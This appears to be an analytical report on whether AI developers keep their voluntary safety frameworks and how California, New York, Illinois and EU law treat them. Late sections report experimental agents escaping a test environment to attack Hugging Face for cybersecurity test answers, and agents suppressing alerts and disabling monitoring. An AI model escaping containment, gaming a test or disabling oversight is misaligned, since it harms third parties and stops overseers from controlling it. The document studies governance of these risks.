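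The drawback of the common formula is that it ignores how much banks know about their borrowers. The older standard rule gave almost every German company the same risk weight, so it could not distinguish sound borrowers from failing ones. The banks' approved models could, and did so slightly better than the models still awaiting approval. Banks were much better at ranking their borrowers than at reporting the overall level of risk, so a supervisor could keep a bank's ranking and raise all its estimates until they matched past defaults. That correction requires thousands of recorded failures, which aircraft regulators and readers of an AI developer's risk report will not have.

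## Have AI developers kept to the safety frameworks they wrote?

Anyone can compare an AI developer's published safety promises with what it did next. Researchers can't check its risk estimates the way they checked German banks' estimates against defaults, because there haven't been thousands of AI disasters to compare them with. AI companies mostly made their safety promises voluntarily, so a company that broke one usually lost some of its reputation and little else.

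### From a test to a signature

A frontier safety framework sets the protection a model needs according to what it can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

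Staff first test the model on biology. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests does not show that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of that question, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it adds the safeguards anyway when it is unsure.

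The safeguards for this threshold are a package called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Programs called classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Outsiders can earn rewards for finding "jailbreaks", tricks that get past the classifiers. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a thief would need to run a copy.

Anthropic's own experts write up the evidence in a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may continue. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models make much of the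 risk unavoidable.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and report the models' limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The original text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company could sign without changing its existing products. The White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance.

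In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 per cent in the version published in 2025 conference proceedings, compared with 52 per cent in the first version. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

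Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half. Some of the 11, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not mainly known for building frontier models, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this promise did not suit every company that signed it.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and companies have good reasons to keep details of their defences secret. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company may have tested its models before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

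At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly overlapping group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also said that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published a framework and name six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A third of these 18 companies therefore did not keep the easiest part of the promise, publishing a framework.

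### Grading the documents

Stelling and colleagues, who work for or with the research organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept. Each framework received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and a phrase like "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The table shows six of the twelve.

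| Developer | Overall score | Score for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

The criteria are deliberately ambitious, and a low score partly reflects how young the field is. The last row matters most because it shows that a company could score three times the median just by adopting the commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

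The frameworks were clearest about how companies decide whether to develop or release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for explaining this. But every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Almost none of the frameworks described how to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. Seven had no role for internal auditors, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

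The graders assessed whether a promise existed, not whether it was a good one, so a framework could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other graders, who counted conduct as well as promises, rated Google DeepMind well above Meta. Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

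The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain. The documents alone don't show how well the frameworks work, so the better evidence is what companies did when a promise became inconvenient.

### Safeguards that the promises produced

The best-documented case is Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy, which required them before it could launch models above the policy's threshold. It found the safeguards affordable, and some other companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons.

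This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and the company might have built classifiers without a policy. The account is still plausible, because a written requirement gives a safety team a strong argument in a dispute over a launch date. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function", and it resembles the routine that Chayes and Chayes describe in governments.

OpenAI's decision to pause some internal work on its model Astra in August 2026 is the other clear case, although a security incident also contributed to the wider slowdown.

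Companies have also kept smaller promises. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the first, on Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Writing the report anyway meant that less depended on that decision.

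None of these cases shows whether harm fell, which is the fourth test. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the classifiers prevented, and the number could be zero, because attacks of this kind are so rare.

### Late and missing documents

In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. In its draft safety framework, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results. The draft also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds.

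Stelling and colleagues report these facts but don't explain xAI's motive. The company may have decided the thresholds were badly designed. But anyone who read only the final version of the framework would not know that xAI had removed a limit its model had already crossed.

Anthropic has been more open about its failures. In October 2024 it listed several ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. In some tests, staff had not used basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk.

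The three-day delay hardly matters, but the weak testing is more serious because a model that does not perform at its best in tests looks safer than it is. As with the companies that used the EPA's Audit Policy, outsiders see only what the company chose to disclose. But they can at least compare Anthropic's conduct with a detailed rule, which is impossible when a company commits only to testing models "as appropriate".

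### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was a "public commitment to a concrete framework" for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to stop scaling up its models or delay their release if they advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still ruled out training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

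Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that promise on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are in the second list, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
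- **Every serious competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all developers of such models can make a strong case for their safety. It will then match their protection, and delay until it can.

Anthropic is no longer in the first situation if even one competitor is close behind, or in the second if even one is careless. The policy therefore doesn't require Anthropic to pause in a close race with at least one careless developer, although that is when a pause would be most expensive and perhaps most needed. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing outside these two situations.

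Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found that tests seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Future models would also need some protections that no single company could provide. The research organisation RAND, for example, described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the old promise by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

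Its main argument was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This may be right. If five developers are a few months apart and one stops for a year, the public still faces models from the other four.

Critics called the change a broken promise. Anthropic can reply that it never refused a pause that the old policy required. It had also said from the start that the policy would evolve. So it probably did not violate the policy as written.

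The critics nevertheless have a good case. Competitors were already building powerful models in 2023, so Anthropic could have raised the argument about racing when it made the promise. Anthropic says it expected even then that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would help by the time it needed those safeguards. It did not make the promise conditional on that help.

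Anthropic's reputation also helped it recruit in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. The pledge to pause was probably one such practice, and if so, it helped Anthropic hire people well before the pledge could have hurt the company.

### What Anthropic added

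Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. At least 200 employees must receive the complete text, and since July 2026 the company has had to disclose each redaction in the public version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is well over 70 pages long. It includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' wishes.

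The second addition is a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal the company chose was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. By its own judgement, reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished this in October 2026, almost three months early.

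The third addition, outside review of some risk reports, could make the biggest difference because a reviewer can publicly contradict the company. A separate yearly review by an outside firm checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

These additions let outsiders see much more of Anthropic's reasoning, but they are mostly procedural. The company gave up a substantive promise and took on a larger obligation to explain itself. NEPA gives some reason to think explanations can improve decisions, since the oil and gas projects improved most while agencies were answering comments, although the agencies also had to worry about lawsuits.

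### Rewriting before the rule applies

The pause was not the first promise that Anthropic revised. The policy's changelog and the company's earlier announcements show several others.

| Earlier position | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Every six months | October 2024, after a late round of tests |
| Apply stricter safeguards to models that can copy themselves and survive without human help | Do more tests and speed up work on safeguards | October 2024 |
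| Define the next safety level before reaching the current one | Commitment dropped | March 2025, about two months before ASL-3 took effect |
| Protect ASL-3 models from most insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded | May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect |
| Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Delay depends on competitors | February 2026 |
| Threshold for automated AI research | Definition narrowed | July 2026, four months before Anthropic judged it met |

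Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and most of the reasons are sensible. Testing every three months, for instance, had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. Other revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for biological weapons in 2025, and later gave the trust more power over outside reviews.

The timing of the changes is more worrying than any single change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write the requirements for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It reached ASL-3 in May 2025, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined". A company learns which rules are impractical by trying to apply them, so honest corrections also tend to come just before or after a rule first applies. An outsider who sees only the dates therefore cannot tell whether a company changed a rule to fix it or to avoid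 complying with it.

Whether a model crosses the threshold for automated research can depend heavily on the definition, which Anthropic has changed. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic now defines it as a doubling of the overall rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective each year, a doubled rate would make it about 81 times more effective (9 × 9) in a year.

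The July revision also covers the case where AI systems doing research only prevent a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without them and they keep it steady, they have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that steady progress gives no sign of a runaway acceleration. That is a fair point, but the revision also means that AI could do much of the research without triggering the rule.

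### Six weeks in November

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The non-profit evaluator METR had already found it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

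Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this point to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically and submit risk reports to outside review, but the policy does not list a pause among these measures.

Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the weights and improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows its developers' intentions and values. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

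This looks like the kind of pause that the 2023 policy promised, but Amodei described it as proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The remaining promises did not clearly require it either. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Given that description, Anthropic would struggle to show that it is clearly ahead.

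The delay is evidence that a developer can slow down without a binding promise, which gives some support to Anthropic's claim that it lost little by dropping one. The policy may have influenced the decision, since it lists security and alignment among the subjects the company should work on at this threshold. Critics were also putting pressure on Anthropic. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose by about 7 per cent after Amodei's announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much. A year-long pause might be a harder test of whether a developer will slow down without a binding promise.

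### If each developer waits for the others

Anthropic's policy now resembles OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* more closely, because both let competitors' behaviour affect how careful the company must be. A safety committee of OpenAI's board can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them, which is a check the other large developers mostly lack.

Google DeepMind instead keeps its discretion through cautious wording. It may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary". It aims to inform governments about a model that reaches a critical level and threatens public safety, but does not commit to publishing its test results. Meta describes possible attacks in more detail than most developers, but its process for adding newly discovered risks starts only if a model could enable an attack from beginning to end, so it might miss a model that makes most of the steps easier.

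Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and that this was hard to assess for companies without a changelog. They also warn that developers who measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together. Suppose three developers each promise to be as careful as the least careful of the other two. If one drops a safeguard, the other two may drop it as well, and all three would then be meeting their promises.

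### What can a company's promise bind?

For a company that can rewrite its promise, rewriting is cheaper than breaking it. Suppose that openly breaking a promise would cost a developer $500 million in lost trust, and rewriting it beforehand would cost $100 million. If keeping the promise costs $50 million, the developer will keep it. If keeping it costs $300 million, the developer will rewrite it, though it would have kept the promise if it couldn't rewrite it. The promise therefore binds the developer only when keeping it costs less than rewriting it. This fits what Anthropic did, since it adopted safeguards that it found affordable and dropped its promise of a pause that might have put it behind its competitors.

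Some features of a policy discourage its developer from rewriting it. Anthropic publishes its old versions and a list of changes, so journalists and employees can see which commitments it has dropped. Its staff can anonymously report violations, and it does not use contracts to stop them from criticising its safety record. But they can report only violations of the current policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. Anthropic can also publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without warning anyone outside the company.

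A fixed policy would have problems too. Anthropic wrote the first version of its safety policy when AI models were mostly chatbots, and some of the rules soon made little sense. If companies could never correct such mistakes, they would probably promise less.

A notice period would be a reasonable compromise. If Anthropic had been required to wait six months before weakening a promise, critics could have contested version 3.0 while the old pledge was still in force. But the pledge would still have expired in August 2026, more than two months before the company judged that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic could also rewrite the notice period itself unless somebody else could enforce it.

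## What changed when AI safety frameworks became law?

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made the framework a legal requirement, but the developer still writes it and can rewrite it.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from models that only its own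 staff use. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. It must also describe its approach to outside assessment, but it doesn't have to hire an assessor.

The framework must deal with "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

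When a large developer releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

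The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. In the worked example of the firm reviewing its own product, a $1 million fine was never enough to make honesty the more profitable choice. But a public lawsuit could cost a developer far more than the fine by frightening customers and investors.

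SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect.

The act also protects employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it had other, legitimate reasons.

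These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a monitoring system doesn't work can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but may have less protection when warning of a danger that breaks no rule. Legislators narrowed the protections late in the process, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that they also weakened the bill as a whole after the technology industry lobbied them.

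### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied most of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in early July with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* compares all three laws.

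| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency |
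| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's most useful additions are in the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California asks only how the developer "approaches" it. Developers pay for the new office, which can write further rules on what they must report or publish. They also need the office's agreement before they change the three-month schedule for reporting on internal use.

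Illinois went furthest by requiring an independent audit every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer complied with the framework requirements, so a company that follows a weak framework could still get a clean report.

Developers may apply the Illinois rules everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many to follow the strictest common standard among the three states. However, Congress could override all three laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

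### Europe's two routes

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on self-assessment in different ways for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these requirements. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework, assesses each model against it and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.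 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike California's attorney general under SB 53, the Commission can also object that a developer has done too little about a risk, even if the developer fully followed its own framework.

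The procedure for high-risk systems is different and is called internal control. The maker checks its own quality-management system, compares its technical file with the Act's requirements on subjects such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that the product matches the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. No outside body has to see the file first. This is the normal procedure in seven of the eight areas on the Act's list, including employment, education and credit scoring. In the eighth, biometrics, a maker needs an outside body to review the system unless it follows official technical standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through those products' own approval process, which often involves an outside body.

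The maker also has some control over whether the high-risk rules apply. If it concludes that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, it can treat the system as not high-risk, as long as it records its reasons. National authorities can ask for that record later, much as the European Chemicals Agency can check a chemical registration. The agency found data missing from most of the registrations it examined.

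These high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even on the original timetable, makers would have had only four months' experience of the procedure by December 2026, so there is almost no evidence of how honestly they use it.

### The missing risk tiers

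One accusation under SB 53 concerned a promise OpenAI had made voluntarily. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three for each.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach.

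The missing cyber tier probably matters little, because OpenAI had publicly given Astra its highest cyber rating under the older framework. The missing loss-of-control tier is more serious. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover that risk, so the older evaluations could not fill the gap. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessment results under its framework. On the reported facts, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument, although no court has decided the question.

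Twelve tiers are missing, one for each of four kinds of risk across three models. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the maximum penalty might be $3 million if a judge counted by model, or $12 million if by tier. The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself, and it could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published a specific promise. This is some evidence that SB 53 helps outsiders hold developers to account.

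### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised by Xinhua in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

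California's reporting rule did not apply. State officials said the incident did not meet the SB 53 threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it
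- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the fourth category could plausibly have covered it. Even then, a developer could argue that it didn't apply because the agents were in a test or the risk of catastrophe had not grown. An attack that did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would also fall outside the first three categories, as would the theft of a dangerous model's weights if nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone. The rule therefore leaves out many near misses, which investigators could learn from before a disaster.

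The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to the fourth category. But the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and the state's first yearly summary, which will omit names, isn't due until January 2027.

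New York and Illinois use the same four categories. Their shorter deadlines would have made no difference, because a 72-hour deadline doesn't help if the developer has nothing to report. Europe's rules might have missed the attack too, since the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

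That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is less clear that it would cover a model that attacks its developer's own systems, though OpenAI also asked for stronger security rules to stop models from circumventing internal controls. The July attack had already embarrassed OpenAI, so the new duty would have done relatively little further damage to its reputation, and it would also have applied to its competitors. The proposal may still be good, because a developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, and a duty to monitor addresses that weakness more directly than a shorter deadline.

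### California sues under older laws

Officials acted without waiting for an amendment. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

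Bonta's suit rests on unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. He is not seeking penalties under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure, closely monitored environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80.

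OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta's complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated the charge that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

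Unfair competition law carries much smaller penalties than SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities, so if a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. A judge could instead count misleading statements, which could make the total much higher.

Bonta also seeks more threatening remedies, asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework faces only a fine. If Bonta wins, the older laws could impose a substantive duty on OpenAI that SB 53 does not.

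The case also shows the importance of outsiders' power to ask questions. The victim discovered the attack, and an official investigation produced the figure of more than 80 incidents. Neither the discovery nor the figure came from a compulsory SB 53 report. But OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of the attack may have made the investigation easier to start, so a company that had not disclosed it might have avoided investigation.

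### When candour becomes evidence

Also in November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under unfair competition law. The groups want a court order rather than money. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and no realistic plan to prevent continued harm. It cites the Hugging Face attack and several incidents that press reports attribute to other models, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

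The advocacy groups' suit is much broader than Bonta's. Bonta accuses one company of misleading the public about particular safeguards, a claim a court can check against records. The groups are asking a judge to decide whether five companies' development of a technology is too dangerous to continue in its present form. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, which may be difficult for some of the groups. No court has ruled on the allegations in either suit.

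Much of the groups' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. The groups quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI will go very badly, and Anthropic's admission to investors that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Bonta likewise cites OpenAI's research on how hard its models are to supervise.

A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from these cases that candid risk reports are dangerous for the company. Companies drew a similar lesson about environmental audits from Colorado's treatment of Coors. SB 53 partly protects candour by keeping incident reports confidential, but its published risk assessments have no such protection. Bonta's case also gives companies a reason to be candid, since he is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly making its testing sound safer than it was. Companies would have the strongest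 reason to be honest if courts severely punished misleading reassurance and counted accurate warnings in the developer's favour.

### "Trust but verify"

The best defence of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims.

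The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which legislators drew on when they wrote the act. AI also fits Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for management-based regulation, because its harms are hard to measure and its developers differ too much for one technical standard. A 2023 law that prescribed particular tests would probably have needed replacing by 2026, much as Anthropic had to replace many of its own early rules.

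So far California has relied much more on trusting developers than on checking them. The law firm Akerman wrote, before Illinois passed its law, that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its framework. SB 53 creates no inspectors and doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to test a model. The office receives the company's own summaries, and the attorney general can sue if somebody notices a breach. Whether a hidden defect comes to light therefore still depends mostly on whistleblowers, victims and watchdogs.

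Singer and colleagues want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Their argument is about what the law could become. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The evidence from the law's first year is mixed. Developers published frameworks that outsiders could compare with their conduct, but the year's most alarming incident fell outside the rule meant to inform officials of such incidents.

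### The price of a precise promise

SB 53 may also discourage developers from writing frameworks detailed enough to verify. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Because developers must then follow those rules, every specific promise they make carries a legal risk.

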